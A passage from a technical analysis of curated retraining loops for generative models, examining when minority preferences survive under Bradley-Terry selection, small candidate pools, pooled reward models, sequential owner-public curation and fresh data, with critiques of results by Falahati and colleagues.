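The update also limits how many kinds of output can survive. Every survivor at rest must satisfy

q · exp r₁ / Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp r₂ / Z₂ = 1

If we plot each kind of output as a point with coordinates exp r₁ and exp r₂, this equation describes a straight line. Any two points lie on a common line, but a third lies on it only by coincidence. Two preferences can therefore sustain at most two kinds of output, apart from exact ties. If group 1 slightly prefers one-sentence answers to two-sentence ones and group 2 doesn't care, the two-sentence answers disappear, just as a second favourite does under a single reward. The claim in the paper's introduction that "diversity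 is preserved" is true of the two basins, but selection still narrows the output within each.

### The bargaining interpretation

*Embrace the Diversity*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, describes the final mixture as one in which the preferences "negotiate a fair allocation". The later paper keeps this idea as Theorem 7, which relies on a concept from the mathematician John Nash.

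In Nash's bargaining problem, two parties can reach an agreement that benefits both. If they fail to agree, each receives a known fallback, called the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over these fallbacks. A weighted version raises each gain to a power that reflects the party's bargaining strength.

Falahati and colleagues let the parties choose among mixtures of two fixed distributions, one in each basin, with a fraction α from the first. A group's utility is its average reward. Its disagreement point is what it would get if the model produced only the other group's favourites. In the running example, group 1 then gains αg and group 2 gains (1 − α)g, so the weighted product is

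(αg)^q · [(1 − α)g]^(1 − q)

The factors of g don't affect where the maximum lies. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to α is q/α − (1 − q)/(1 − α), which is zero at α = q. Group 1 makes 30% of the selections, so it should get 30% of the output.

The algebra is correct, but the bargaining solution matches the loop's resting share only in the limit of well-separated preferences or, by symmetry, when q is exactly one half. The solution is α = q for every gap g, whereas at q = 0.3 the loop's resting share is 28% when g = 3 and 7% when g = 1. In the paper's own numerical runs, the mean squared difference between the final split and q was 0.017 when the favourites were one unit apart and 0.00005 when they were two units apart.

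The answer also depends largely on the choice of disagreement point, or fallback. If a group's fallback is total defeat, a mixture without its favourites gives it no gain and makes the product zero, so no bargain can leave it with nothing. If the fallback were instead an even mix of short and long answers, neither group could gain unless the other lost, so the only possible bargain would be 50%, whatever the value of q. The paper gives no independent reason why total defeat should be the fallback in a retraining loop, where nobody negotiates.

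There is a different product that the large-pool loop does maximise, with no need for separated preferences:

Z₁^q · Z₂^(1 − q)

Because the logarithm is concave, one round raises the logarithm of this product by at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. The product therefore never falls, and it stops rising only when the model stops changing. If the list of outputs is finite and all of them are present at the start, the loop ends at the product's maximum. This result also covers the compromise example with unequal starting shares, and it shows that the two-style loop settles on one split rather than keep moving between Lemma 5's bounds.

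This product also has the form of a weighted Nash bargain, with average exponential reward as the utility and zero as the fallback. But it doesn't guarantee a minority any share of the output. At q = 0.25 and g = 1, the product is highest when the model gives no short answers, whereas under the bargain in Theorem 7 group 1 would get a quarter of the output. Since the Nash label fits both, it is weak support on its own for calling the result fair. Even when the split matches q, it is only as fair as q, which may reflect who clicks most.

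### The same equation in population genetics

Biologists have studied this update since the 1950s as a model of how one species can maintain two genetic types. Kisdi (2001), in *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models*, gives the version for two habitats and organisms with one copy of each gene, and credits it to Levene (1953). Each organism grows up in one of the two habitats, and each type survives better in one of them. Crowding then reduces each habitat's population to a fixed size. The survivors reproduce, and their offspring spread at random across both habitats.

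The equation for a type's frequency matches the large-pool update term by term. A habitat's fixed share of the survivors replaces q, and survival within a habitat replaces exp r. The fixed total per habitat has the same effect as a group's fixed share of the selections, since a type that is rare overall still has its own habitat to fill.

De Meeûs and Goudet had found that a single intermediate type always takes over in the long run, whereas Kisdi and Geritz had found that two specialised types often persist. To resolve this disagreement, Kisdi showed that the outcome depends on the shape of the trade-off. On a plot of each type's survival in the second habitat against its survival in the first, a curve that bulges outward favours one generalist, while a curve that sags inward can support two specialists. The same rule applies to medium answers, which take over when their point lies above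 the line joining the points for short and long answers.

For bell-shaped survival curves of equal width, Kisdi and Geritz had also worked out how far apart the two optima must be before the intermediate type is displaced. If one habitat has a share c, the squared distance, measured in standard deviations of the curve, must exceed 1/[c(1 − c)]. The distance must therefore exceed two standard deviations for equal habitats and 3.3 for a split of 10 to 90. The more lopsided the selections are, the further apart the favourites must be. Falahati and colleagues use rewards that fall with the square of the distance from each favourite, which makes exp r a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71. For equal groups, the transition should then occur at a distance of about 1.4, if nothing else rescales the rewards. They report a transition near 2 in their simulations, which use finite pools and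 samples.

Geneticists have long doubted whether the mechanism is robust. In *Polymorphism in a varied environment*, Maynard Smith and Hoekstra (1980) considered two types, one that survives better in the first habitat and one that survives better, by the same percentage, in the second. When the advantage is 10%, both types persist only if the first habitat supplies between 50% and 55% of the population. When it is 1%, the range shrinks to 50% to 50.5%. They concluded that differences between habitats alone can maintain variety only if the selective advantages are large.

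Weak preferences have the same effect in the retraining loop. At g = 0.1, where people pick their favourite from a mixed pair 52.5% of the time, both styles survive only if q is between 47.5% and 52.5%. At g = 3, the range is about 5% to 95%.

Maynard Smith and Hoekstra also contrast Levene's model with one by Dempster, in which crowding doesn't fix each habitat's contribution, so a type that does well adds more adults to the population. Coexistence is then impossible, however strong the selection. Dempster's model corresponds to the retraining loop without quotas. If people who see few answers they like also select fewer answers, q falls as their favourites become scarce, and the loop loses some of the protection that the coexistence result depends on.

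## Theory: few candidates, averaged ratings and the survival of minority preferences

The proof that two preferences can coexist depends on very large candidate pools. People who rate answers for a developer usually compare two at a time, and Midjourney shows its users four pictures. If both groups' preferences are equally strong, a group that makes a quarter of all selections loses its style completely with pools of four, and even a group that makes 49% loses it with pools of two.

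### Pools of two

Falahati and colleagues start from an update that is exact for any pool size, their Lemma 1:

p_next(x) = p(x) · [q · H₁(x) + (1 − q) · H₂(x)]

H₁ and H₂ are the expected advantage of output x under each group's reward, calculated for K candidates.

For K = 2 and the two styles of the running example, Lemma 1 reduces to one line. Let w be the overall chance that a short answer beats a long one, averaged over the two groups:

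w = [q · e^g + (1 − q)] / (e^g + 1)

Short answers win every pair that contains only short answers and a fraction w of the mixed pairs, so

a_next = a² + 2a(1 − a)w = a + a(1 − a)(2w − 1)

The factor 2w − 1 equals (2q − 1)(e^g − 1)/(e^g + 1), which is positive whenever q is above one half. Short answers then gain share in every round until only short answers remain.

With q = 0.6 and g = 1, the share of short answers rises from 50% to 52% in the first round, reaches 72% after ten rounds and passes 99% after about fifty. Stronger preferences only speed this up. At g = 3, the share reaches 87% after ten rounds, whereas it would settle at 61% with the same two groups and a very large pool.

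A fixed share of the selections does little to help a rare style here, because when short answers are rare, almost every pair consists of two long ones and group 1 has to select one of them.

With only two styles, the mixed population also chooses exactly as a single curator with a weaker preference would. At q = 0.6 and g = 1, that curator's preference gap is ln[w/(1 − w)], or 0.19. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues about one fixed reward therefore covers this case, even though two groups with opposite tastes make the selections.

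The smaller group's style can win if that group has a larger gap. Suppose 40% of selections come from people with a gap of 3 in favour of short answers, and 60% from people with a gap of 0.5 in favour of long ones. Then w is 0.61, and short answers take over. Except in an exact tie, a pool of two always ends with one of the two styles.

With more than two kinds of output, the pairwise update becomes

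H(x) = 1 + average over rivals y of [chance that x beats y − chance that y beats x]

A Condorcet winner, an output that beats each other output in more than half of their comparisons, has H above 1 in every round and takes over. It may be the favourite of only a small group. If ten groups each prefer their own style by the same margin and are indifferent among the rest, the largest group's style takes over, even if that group makes only 12% of the selections.

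The type of answer that takes over may also be nobody's favourite. Suppose q = 0.6 and g = 3, and add medium-length answers that both groups value at 2. Medium answers beat short ones 51% of the time and long ones 64% of the time, so they displace both. If the groups are equal in size, a compromise wins once its value exceeds half the gap g, or 1.5. With a very large pool of candidates, it would have to exceed 2.36. Compared with choosing from a large pool, pairwise choice therefore makes it harder for minority preferences to survive but easier for compromises to win.

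Some populations have no Condorcet winner, because three groups can rank three outputs in a cycle (ABC, BCA and CAB). The outputs' shares then rise and fall in turn, in widening swings.

### The survival threshold for any pool size

Falahati and colleagues do not calculate how large a minority must be to survive in a finite pool, but this follows from their Lemma 1 in a few steps.

Suppose short answers are so rare that a pool contains at most one. A short answer then faces K − 1 long ones. Group 1 picks it with probability e^g/(e^g + K − 1), and group 2 picks it with probability 1/[1 + (K − 1)e^g]. One round multiplies the share of short answers by

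K · { q · e^g/(e^g + K − 1) + (1 − q)/[1 + (K − 1)e^g] }

Short answers recover if this is above 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for q gives the survival threshold:

q > (e^g + K − 1) / [K(e^g + 1)]

The right-hand side equals 1/(1 + e^g) + (1/K) · (e^g − 1)/(e^g + 1). The first term is the threshold for very large pools, and the second is the extra share that a minority needs because the pool is small. At K = 2, the two terms add up to one half for any g.

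If everyone always picks their favourite style when it is available, the threshold is 1/K. A lone short answer is one of K candidates and wins whenever group 1 chooses, so short answers gain share only if group 1 makes more than 1/K of the choices.

| Pool size K | Threshold, g = 1 | Threshold, g = 3 | Threshold, fully decisive raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 33% |
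| 4 | 38% | 27% | 25% |
| 10 | 32% | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 27% | 5.6% | 1% |
| Very large | 27% | 4.7% | 0% |

The calculation assumed that short answers were already rare, but the threshold holds from any starting mix. A pool with j short answers favours them, meaning that they win it more often than their j places would suggest, when

q · [j + (K − j)e^g] > (1 − q) · [j · e^g + K − j]

As j rises, the left side falls and the right side grows. So if a pool with a single short answer doesn't favour short answers, no pool does, and short answers lose share from the first round. If both groups are above the threshold, the same ordering implies exactly one resting share between 0 and 1, and the loop approaches it from either side.

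A minority preference can survive with less than its proportionate share. With q = 0.3, g = 3 and a very large pool, short answers settled at 28%. With a pool of four they settle at 7%, because at that share three-quarters of the pools contain no short answer for group 1 to choose. Even if raters are fully decisive, short answers reach only 12% with a pool of four.

The thresholds are consistent with what Falahati and colleagues prove about finite pools. According to their Remark 1, the large-pool update remains valid near the two groups' favourites up to an error of order √(log K / K), and a lemma in their appendix proves this for pools of three or more. The threshold approaches its large-pool value faster, at rate 1/K. But the error bound contains unspecified constants that depend on the range of rewards, so it guarantees little for a particular small pool. At g = 3, group 1's choices multiply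 the probability of a very rare short answer by 20 in the large-pool formula, but by only 3.5 when K is 4.

They also ran a toy loop with pools of 16, 32, 256, 512 and 1,024 candidates. The curves nearly coincided for pools of 256 or more, and they take this as support for using the large-pool limit to predict practical settings. That seems too generous, because they tested no pool as small as those people usually choose from, and they measured average reward and overall variety, not whether a minority survives. At g = 3, the threshold for a pool of 16 is still 10%, about twice the large-pool value.

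### Raters whose tastes vary from candidate to candidate

Zhao and colleagues also study a closed loop with disagreeing raters, and they reach a single winner even with very large pools. The difference lies in how they model disagreement. Each candidate in the pool gets its own random adjustment ε, drawn independently of the adjustments for the other candidates, and candidate k wins with probability proportional to

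exp[r(x_k) + ε_k(x_k)]

They say that ε represents both the inconsistency of a single rater and differences in taste between raters. Averaging over it gives each output one number:

Q(x) = exp r(x) · average of exp ε(x)

Their Theorem 4.3 has the same form as the result for one fixed reward, with Q in place of exp r, so only the outputs with the highest Q remain.

We can put the two groups of the running example into this model. Let a newly drawn person score each candidate, so that a short answer scores g with probability q and 0 otherwise, while a long answer scores 0 with probability q and g otherwise. For very large pools, their theorem allows noise of this kind. It gives

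Q(short) = q · e^g + (1 − q) and Q(long) = q + (1 − q) · e^g

With q = 0.3 and g = 3, these are 6.7 and 14.4, so the odds of a short answer roughly halve in every round and short answers eventually disappear. If one person judges the whole pool instead, the share of short answers settles at 28%.

A person who likes short answers gives a high score to every short answer in the pool, and these compete with one another for that person's one selection. If a different person scores each candidate instead, all the scores go into one total. The update is then the same as without quotas, and a scarce style gets no extra help. This could describe a site where a different visitor rates each picture and a program compares the ratings afterwards, but not a Midjourney user looking at four pictures.

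Falahati and colleagues distinguish their work from this model by saying that its raters share a common preference and differ only by random perturbation. That description is fair for small pools, where Zhao and colleagues require the noise to have the same distribution for every output. Q is then exp r times a constant, and the loop ends on the outputs with the highest r. But the large-pool version can represent raters with two opposite tastes, as above, and it still produces one winner, because the independent draws remove the balance whether or not a common preference exists. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their small-pool results hold when the noise distribution differs between outputs.

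Q also favors outputs that divide people. If half of all raters give a picture 3 and half give it 0, its average exponential score is 10.5, the same as if everyone had given it 2.36. The divisive picture therefore displaces one that everyone scores at 2.3, even though its average score is 1.5.

### One reward model for everybody

Developers often use one reward model, trained on comparisons from many raters, to select among candidates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed what such a model learns in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

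They prove that the fitted model ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

BC(x) = average over all outputs y of the chance that a random rater prefers x to y

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any output. It implies that RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model always chooses the output with the highest Borda count, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes.

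In the running example, the pooled model learns a gap of ln[w/(1 − w)] between short and long answers. If the preference gaps are equal, it ranks the majority's style first, and a closed loop curated by this model converges to that style at any pool size. A reward model can score a thousand candidates, but a large pool no longer protects the minority and only makes the majority's style spread faster.

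With three or more outputs, pooling can pick a different winner from the one the same raters would choose directly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If each person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count even though three of the five people prefer blue to everything else.

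A closed loop curated by a frozen reward model fitted to these comparisons would end with only red. If the five people instead do the selecting themselves, from pools of two, with equal numbers of selections and each colour starting at a third, blue eventually replaces the other two colours. Red gains the most in the first round because, with K = 2, the factor H(x) is exactly twice the chance that x beats a random output of the current model, and at equal shares that chance is the Borda count. But red's lead comes from easy wins over green. As green disappears, red is compared with blue more often and loses three times out of five. Red stays ahead for three rounds, and blue overtakes it in the fourth. The frozen model keeps its original ranking, which depended on how common green was when people gave their ratings.

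Pooling ratings also hides how much an outcome matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who needed the information lose a great deal. In their model, each person picks the option they prefer, so mild and strong preferences count the same.

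Noisy choices reveal some of this intensity, since people make fewer mistakes when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far this helps. Their users have utilities between 0 and 1 and follow Bradley–Terry choice, with a parameter β that sets how consistently they pick what they like better. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case over populations. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

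(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so every method leaves some population with only about 40% of the average utility it could have had. RLHF's distortion is higher, at least roughly β, and can grow exponentially in β when the trained model must also stay close to the original one.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. It comes close to the best possible guarantee on average ratings, but this doesn't ensure that minority preferences survive. With only two styles, the unbeaten mix consists entirely of the one that wins more often, so if a majority prefers long answers, short ones disappear.

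### Keeping the groups' ratings apart

The obvious remedy is to stop pooling ratings from different groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys methods that train several reward models, each for a distinct part of the population. In the procedure that *PAFO* (2026) describes, the developer first trains a reward model on everyone's data. This model mostly learns the majority's tastes. The developer then fine-tunes a separate copy of it for each minority group, using that group's comparisons.

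This requires group labels. According to Gölz and colleagues, a developer who has only one unlabelled comparison from each person can't sort people into groups and estimate a reward for each group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the related point that even training a single model to maximise average reward may require information about rater types that developers often lack.

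Predefined groups are unnecessary if each rater can be tracked across many comparisons. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small set of shared reward functions and gives each rater a personal set of weights on them. Each rater then has an individual reward model and is a potential jury member. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that developers should test such models separately for each group, because a good average score can hide failures for some groups.

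In a retraining loop, however, separate reward models protect a minority only if the developer uses them separately. Suppose a developer fits one model per group and then ranks candidates by the weighted average q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₂. This average is a single fixed reward under which short answers lead by (2q − 1)g, so the majority's style takes over as before. If the developer instead draws one of the two models for each selection, with probabilities q and 1 − q, Lemma 1 applies. Because a program can choose from a pool of a thousand candidates, the survival threshold at g = 3 falls to about 5%. Automated curation could therefore protect minorities much better than people choosing between two answers, but it gives them no protection if the developer averages the scores.

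Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an intermediate approach, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each output. A wide spread reveals hidden disagreement even without labels. The developer must still decide how to rank the distributions. A cautious rule that penalises spread favours outputs that nobody objects to, whereas Zhao and colleagues' Q is biased towards divisive ones.

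### Losing a style by chance

These thresholds assume unlimited samples. A real training set contains a finite number n of selections, and a style that makes up a share s of what curators select on average is missing from it with probability (1 − s)^n. If the next model copies its training data exactly, a style missing from one training set never returns, as in a closed loop without curation.

A common style has a negligible risk of disappearing by chance in any one round. The text experiment by Falahati and colleagues selects 200 texts per round from its current pool. If the selections were independent, a style with a 7% share would be absent from all 200 less than once in a million rounds, and a style with a 1% share would be absent 13% of the time.

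Large candidate pools don't remove this limit. If a small group with very strong preferences makes 0.2% of the selections, an unlimited pool would in theory preserve its style at a share of about 0.2%. But if the training set holds 500 selections, each round has a 37% chance of including none from the group, and the style would probably last only two or three rounds. With 10,000 selections per round, that chance is about two in a billion.

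The number of distinct candidates matters as well as the number of selections. In one of their simulations, Falahati and colleagues draw 100 candidates per round and make all 500 selections from those same 100. An output with a 1% share is missing from the candidates 37% of the time, and no amount of selecting can then put it into the training set. (Their model in that simulation is a smooth curve fitted to points, so unlike a perfect copier it can produce points it hasn't seen.)

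How well a style recovers from a bad round depends on the pool size. Suppose q = 0.3 and g = 3, and only one short answer remains in a large training set. With a very large pool, that answer leaves six successors on average in the next round, and short answers recover more than 99% of the time. With a pool of four, it leaves 1.09 successors on average. Short answers are still above their survival threshold and would certainly recover if samples were unlimited. Starting from a single copy, however, they die out about 84% of the time.

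If two equal groups choose from pools of two candidates, neither style has an advantage, whatever its current share, so chance alone decides which one survives. Starting from an even split, one style disappears after about 1.4n rounds on average, where n is the number of selections in the training set. For 500 selections, that is roughly 700 rounds.

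## Theory: preferences applied one after another

The two groups in the running example share every round, but in a commercial service they may act in turn. The company chooses which outputs its next model learns from, and users then choose which of the new model's outputs to pass on. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop of this kind and concludes that if the two parties want different things, the company's preference fixes the range of outputs and the public can only choose within it. The paper's equations support this for a loop in which the public's choices never reach the next model. If those choices do reach it, the stronger preference can prevail, whichever party holds it.

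### The owner and the public

Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The owner (the company) draws pools of K outputs from the current model and keeps one from each by Bradley–Terry choice, with reward r_O.
2. The owner trains the next model on the outputs it kept.
3. The public sees pools of M outputs from the new model and keeps one from each, with reward r_P.
4. The public's picks join a dataset that grows from round to round.

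The outcome depends on how far the owner's favourites, meaning the outputs with the highest r_O, coincide with the public's.

- If the two sets of favourites are the same, they take over (Theorem 1).
- If the sets partly overlap, only the overlap survives (Theorem 3). An owner who likes short and medium answers equally, and a public that likes medium and long ones equally, end up with medium answers.
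- If the sets have nothing in common, the owner's favourites survive, and among these only the ones the public likes best (Theorem 4). Suppose the owner likes all short answers equally, while the public prefers long answers and, failing that, short answers with an example. The model should end up giving short answers with an example.

In all three cases the survivors keep their starting proportions to one another, and the share of everything else falls exponentially.

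A single rule covers all three theorems. It selects the outputs that the owner ranks highest, then keeps the ones among them that the public ranks highest, so the public's preference matters only where the owner is indifferent. Voting theorists call such a rule a serial dictatorship.

Falahati and colleagues' theorems show that, for a given owner, full agreement leaves all the owner's favourites in place, while disagreement can only remove some of them. This counts against their suggestion that some disagreement may be necessary for a healthy range of outputs. Full agreement, which they call a "consensus trap", is also not a case of dominance, since neither party loses anything it likes best.

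### Whether the public's choices reach the model

The paper's second assumption sets the next model equal to the owner's selection:

p_next(x) = p(x) · H_O(x)

H_O is the expected advantage of output x under the owner's reward. Neither the public's reward nor the outputs the public picked appear in this equation, so the loop is the single-curator loop of Ferbach and colleagues. It ends with all the owner's favourites in their starting proportions. This assumption gives the owner priority but leaves the public with no influence. That contradicts Theorem 4, in which the public refines the outcome within the owner's range. It also contradicts Theorem 3, because short answers would survive alongside medium ones in the example of overlapping tastes.

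The description of the loop leaves room for a different version. Falahati and colleagues say that the owner's pool comes from the dataset, which contains the public's earlier picks, but they then treat it as a sample from the model. In their simulations, the owner does select from data that includes those picks. If the public's latest picks form the owner's next pool, both parties shape the next model. With very large pools, each stage multiplies an output's probability by an exponential factor, so one full round gives

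p_next(x) proportional to p(x) · exp r_P(x) · exp r_O(x) = p(x) · exp[r_O(x) + r_P(x)]

The sum of the two rewards now acts as one fixed reward, and the outputs with the highest sum take over.

Suppose the owner prefers short answers by 1 and the public prefers long ones by 3. Theorem 4 predicts that only short answers survive. In the summed version, long answers lead by 2, and the odds of a short answer fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each round. If both kinds start out equally common, short answers drop to 12% after one round and 2% after two.

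| Favourites | The paper's theorems | Only the owner's picks train the model | The public's picks form the owner's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Shared favourites | Shared favourites | Shared favourites |
| Overlapping | The overlap | All the owner's favourites | The overlap |
| Disjoint | The owner's favourites that the public likes best | All the owner's favourites | Outputs with the highest summed reward |

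The summed version differs from the theorems only when the favourites don't overlap. When they do, the outputs in the overlap maximise both rewards, so no other output can have a higher sum. Neither version yields all three theorems.

An output that is nobody's favourite can also win in the summed version. If both parties have a gap of 3 and value medium answers at 2, medium answers have a sum of 4, while short and long ones have 3 each. Medium answers win here whenever both parties value them above 1.5, compared with a threshold of 2.36 when two equal groups with very large pools share every round.

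The paper's dataset keeps all earlier picks, which slows the loop without changing the winner. If every round adds the same number of picks and the owner selects from the whole dataset, short answers still disappear in the example with gaps of 1 and 3. But once they are rare, their share falls by a factor of only about seven each time the number of rounds grows tenfold, far slower than the exponential decline in the theorems.

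### When the owner does have priority

Theorem 4 holds in full if the owner blocks some outputs outright and is indifferent among the rest. For example, if a filter removes every long answer, the public can choose only among short ones, and its choices decide which of those survive. Blocking an answer means giving it a reward of minus infinity, which the paper rules out by assuming that both rewards are bounded. With bounded rewards, the owner still prevails if its reward for its favourite outputs exceeds its reward for any other output by more than the whole range of the public's reward.

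A company might also mix the public's picks with unselected outputs of the current model. Let s be the share of the owner's candidates that come from the public's picks. In the example with gaps of 1 and 3 and very large pools, short answers take over if s is below 9%, and long answers take over if s is above 67%. In between, both styles persist. For example, short answers are at 83% when s is 30%.

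The case where long answers are very rare confirms the lower limit. They are then about 20 (e³) times as common among the public's picks as in the model's output, so the mixed pool contains 1 + 19.1s times as many of them as an unmixed one. The owner's selection then divides their share by 2.72. Long answers recover only if 1 + 19.1s exceeds 2.72, so s must be above 9%.

The owner can also gain an advantage from larger pools, since a company can score thousands of outputs with a program while a user may compare only two. Choosing from pairs can at most double a style's share in one round, while an owner with a very large pool and a gap of only 1 cuts a rare style's share by a factor of 2.72. Once nearly all answers are short, long ones can't recover, even if the public picks a long answer every time it sees one. If the owner's gap is 1 and the public's is 3, short answers take over from an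 even start, although the public's preference is three times as strong. If the public chooses from four outputs instead of two, long answers win again.

### Whether going first matters

With two parties, the order in which preferences are applied changes very little. One loop runs owner, public, owner, public, and the other runs public, owner, public, owner. After the first step of the second loop, the two sequences are identical, so who goes first can affect the final outcome only by changing the starting point. Falahati and colleagues nevertheless attribute the owner's power to a "first-mover advantage", and Falahati concludes in the thesis that the order "plays a critical role".

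In the summed version, the starting point doesn't affect which outputs win, so the order doesn't either. In the loop as the paper defines it, the public would win if the two parties swapped positions, because the public's selection would then train the model. The public would also win going second if the company trained the model only on the public's picks.

Small pools allow a first-mover advantage, in which a style with a large enough lead takes over. Suppose both parties have a gap of 1, and each chooses from pairs drawn from the results of the other's choices. When short answers are rare, the owner's stage multiplies their share by 1.46 and the public's stage multiplies it by 0.54. Together the two stages multiply it by 0.79, so short answers decline. Long answers decline in the same way when they are rare.

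When short and long answers start out equally common, the style preferred by whichever party goes first takes the lead. If the owner goes first, short answers reach 51% after one full round and 60% after ten, and eventually displace long ones. Long answers win by the same margins if the public goes first. But if short answers start below 44%, they lose even when the owner goes first.

### The incentive to exaggerate

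According to the paper's Theorem 6, neither party can gain by misreporting its reward, whatever the other party reports. This holds in a serial dictatorship, where an honest owner gets its favourites and an honest public gets the best of what remains. It also holds if only the owner's picks train the model, but then the public has no reason to lie simply because its report has no effect.

In the summed version, a party can gain by exaggerating its preference. If the owner reports its true gap of 1 and the public its true gap of 3, the model ends up giving only long answers, which the owner likes less. If the owner instead acts as though its gap were 4, short answers lead by 1, the model ends up giving only short answers, and the owner's average reward rises by 1. The public could respond by claiming a gap of 5. Each party can always exaggerate more than the other, so no pair of reports is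 stable.

A party can do this without submitting a false reward. It can exaggerate by picking its favourite style whenever that style appears, which a user may do anyway.

Exaggerating also helps a group when groups share each round, but the fixed share of selections limits the gain. With q = 0.3, g = 1 and very large pools, short answers end up at 7% if both groups choose honestly. Group 1 can raise this to 47% by picking a short answer every time. If group 2 then picks a long answer every time, short answers settle at 30%, which is group 1's share of the selections.

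### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 5 concerns two parties whose sets of favourites differ. It lists three properties that one might want from the loop:

- Full coverage means that outputs only the owner ranks highest and outputs only the public ranks highest both keep a positive share.
- Symmetric influence means that exchanging the two parties' rewards doesn't change the final mix.
- Independence of the starting point means that all starting models capable of producing every output lead to the same final mix.

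Falahati and colleagues claim that no recursive mechanism based on Bradley–Terry choice can have all three properties. In the loop they define, full coverage is impossible even without the other two, because outputs that only the public ranks highest always disappear.

In the summed version, both parties' favourites can survive only if their summed rewards tie, for example when the owner prefers short answers by 3 and the public prefers long ones by 3. The odds are then the same after every complete round, so a model that starts with 10% short answers still has 10%, and one that starts with 90% still has 90%. Coverage and symmetry hold, but the outcome depends entirely on the starting point. If one party's preference is even slightly stronger, the other party's style disappears and coverage fails.

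The group's later paper on simultaneous choice contains a counterexample to the general claim. In the model of Falahati and colleagues, suppose two groups with opposite gaps of 3 each make half of the selections in every round. Short answers settle at 50% whether they start at 10% or 90%, so both styles survive. Exchanging the groups' rewards doesn't change this result, which holds for very large pools and for pools of four.

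The later paper cites *The Alignment Game* only as evidence that stakeholders disagree, and doesn't discuss its impossibility theorem. The two results are compatible if the theorem applies only to loops in which one party selects from what the other has already selected. Successive stages multiply their effects on an output's probability, whereas a shared round averages them, and this averaging allows a scarce style to recover.

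Even in the later paper, the outcome can depend on the starting point. Its Proposition 4 implies that if a group likes all its favourites equally, those favourites keep their starting proportions to one another, as tied outputs do under a single reward.

*The Alignment Game* also shows, in Theorem 7, that an asymmetric sequential mechanism can't combine three properties: the order of the parties makes no difference, the outcome is unique, and no alternative would benefit one party without harming the other. The summed version with very large pools comes close to having all three. The order makes no difference, and any alternative that benefited one party without harming the other would have a higher sum than the winner, which is impossible. The outcome is unique unless there is a tie for the highest sum.

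### Taking turns between rounds

Preferences can also alternate over longer periods, for instance if a developer hires one set of raters for some versions of a model and a different set for others. Suppose group 1 judges 30 of 50 rounds and group 2 judges the other 20, with g = 1 and very large pools. Each of group 1's rounds multiplies the odds of a short answer by e, and each of group 2's rounds divides them by e. Over the 50 rounds, the odds grow by

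e³⁰ / e²⁰ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000

From an even start, short answers end up at 99.995% of the output.

If the same 60/40 split applies within every round instead, the resting share from the two-preference model is

a* = (0.6 × 3.72 − 1) / 1.72, or about 72%

The next table compares the two arrangements. In the column for taking turns, group 1 judges three rounds, group 2 judges the next two, and the pattern repeats.

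| Round | Short answers, groups take turns | Short answers, groups share every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 65% |
| 10 | 88% | 69% |
| 20 | 98% | 71% |
| 50 | 99.995% | 72% |

Suppose long answers are already rare. A round judged by group 2 multiplies their share by about 2.72, and a round judged by group 1 multiplies it by about 0.37. A cycle with two turns for group 2 and three for group 1 multiplies it by 2.72² × 0.37³, or about 0.37, so long answers decline. A shared round multiplies it by the weighted average, 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 0.37, or about 1.31, so they recover. This weighted average is always at least as large as the average growth factor per round when the groups take turns (the weighted geometric mean), so a rare style never does worse with shared rounds.

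When the groups take turns and the pools are very large, both styles persist only if the number of turns multiplied by the gap is the same for both groups. A group with fewer turns can therefore win if it cares more. For example, 20 turns with a gap of 2 outweigh 30 turns with a gap of 1. If the groups instead share rounds and both have a gap of 1, both styles survive for any q between 27% and 73%.

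A developer could easily confuse the two arrangements, because in the paper on simultaneous choice, Falahati and colleagues describe their method as alternating between rewards, although their algorithm draws a new reward for every selection. If a developer drew one reward per round instead, even two equal groups would not produce a stable balance. The log odds between the two styles would rise or fall by 1 at random each round. Starting from an even split, one style would make up more than 90% of the output after 100 rounds in about three out of four runs.

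The length of each turn matters when the training set is finite. If group 1 judges ten rounds in a row with g = 1, long answers fall from 50% to 0.005%. In theory, ten rounds judged by group 2 would then restore the even split. But a training set of 500 selections would almost certainly contain no long answers by the end of group 1's turn, so group 2 would have none to pick. If the groups swapped after every round, the share of short answers would move between 50% and 73%, and neither style would be at risk of disappearing in a single turn.

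## Theory: fresh data added in every round

A style that disappears from a closed loop can't return. But if fresh data from outside the loop makes up a constant share of every training set, no style in that data can disappear, no matter who does the selecting. A style can still become very rare, and how rare depends mainly on the amount and content of the fresh data.

### A floor under every output

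Write f for the share of fresh data in each training set and p_fresh(x) for the frequency of output x in that data. With perfect retraining, the update becomes

p_next(x) = f · p_fresh(x) + (1 − f) · p(x) · H(x)

The second term can't be negative, so

p_next(x) ≥ f · p_fresh(x)

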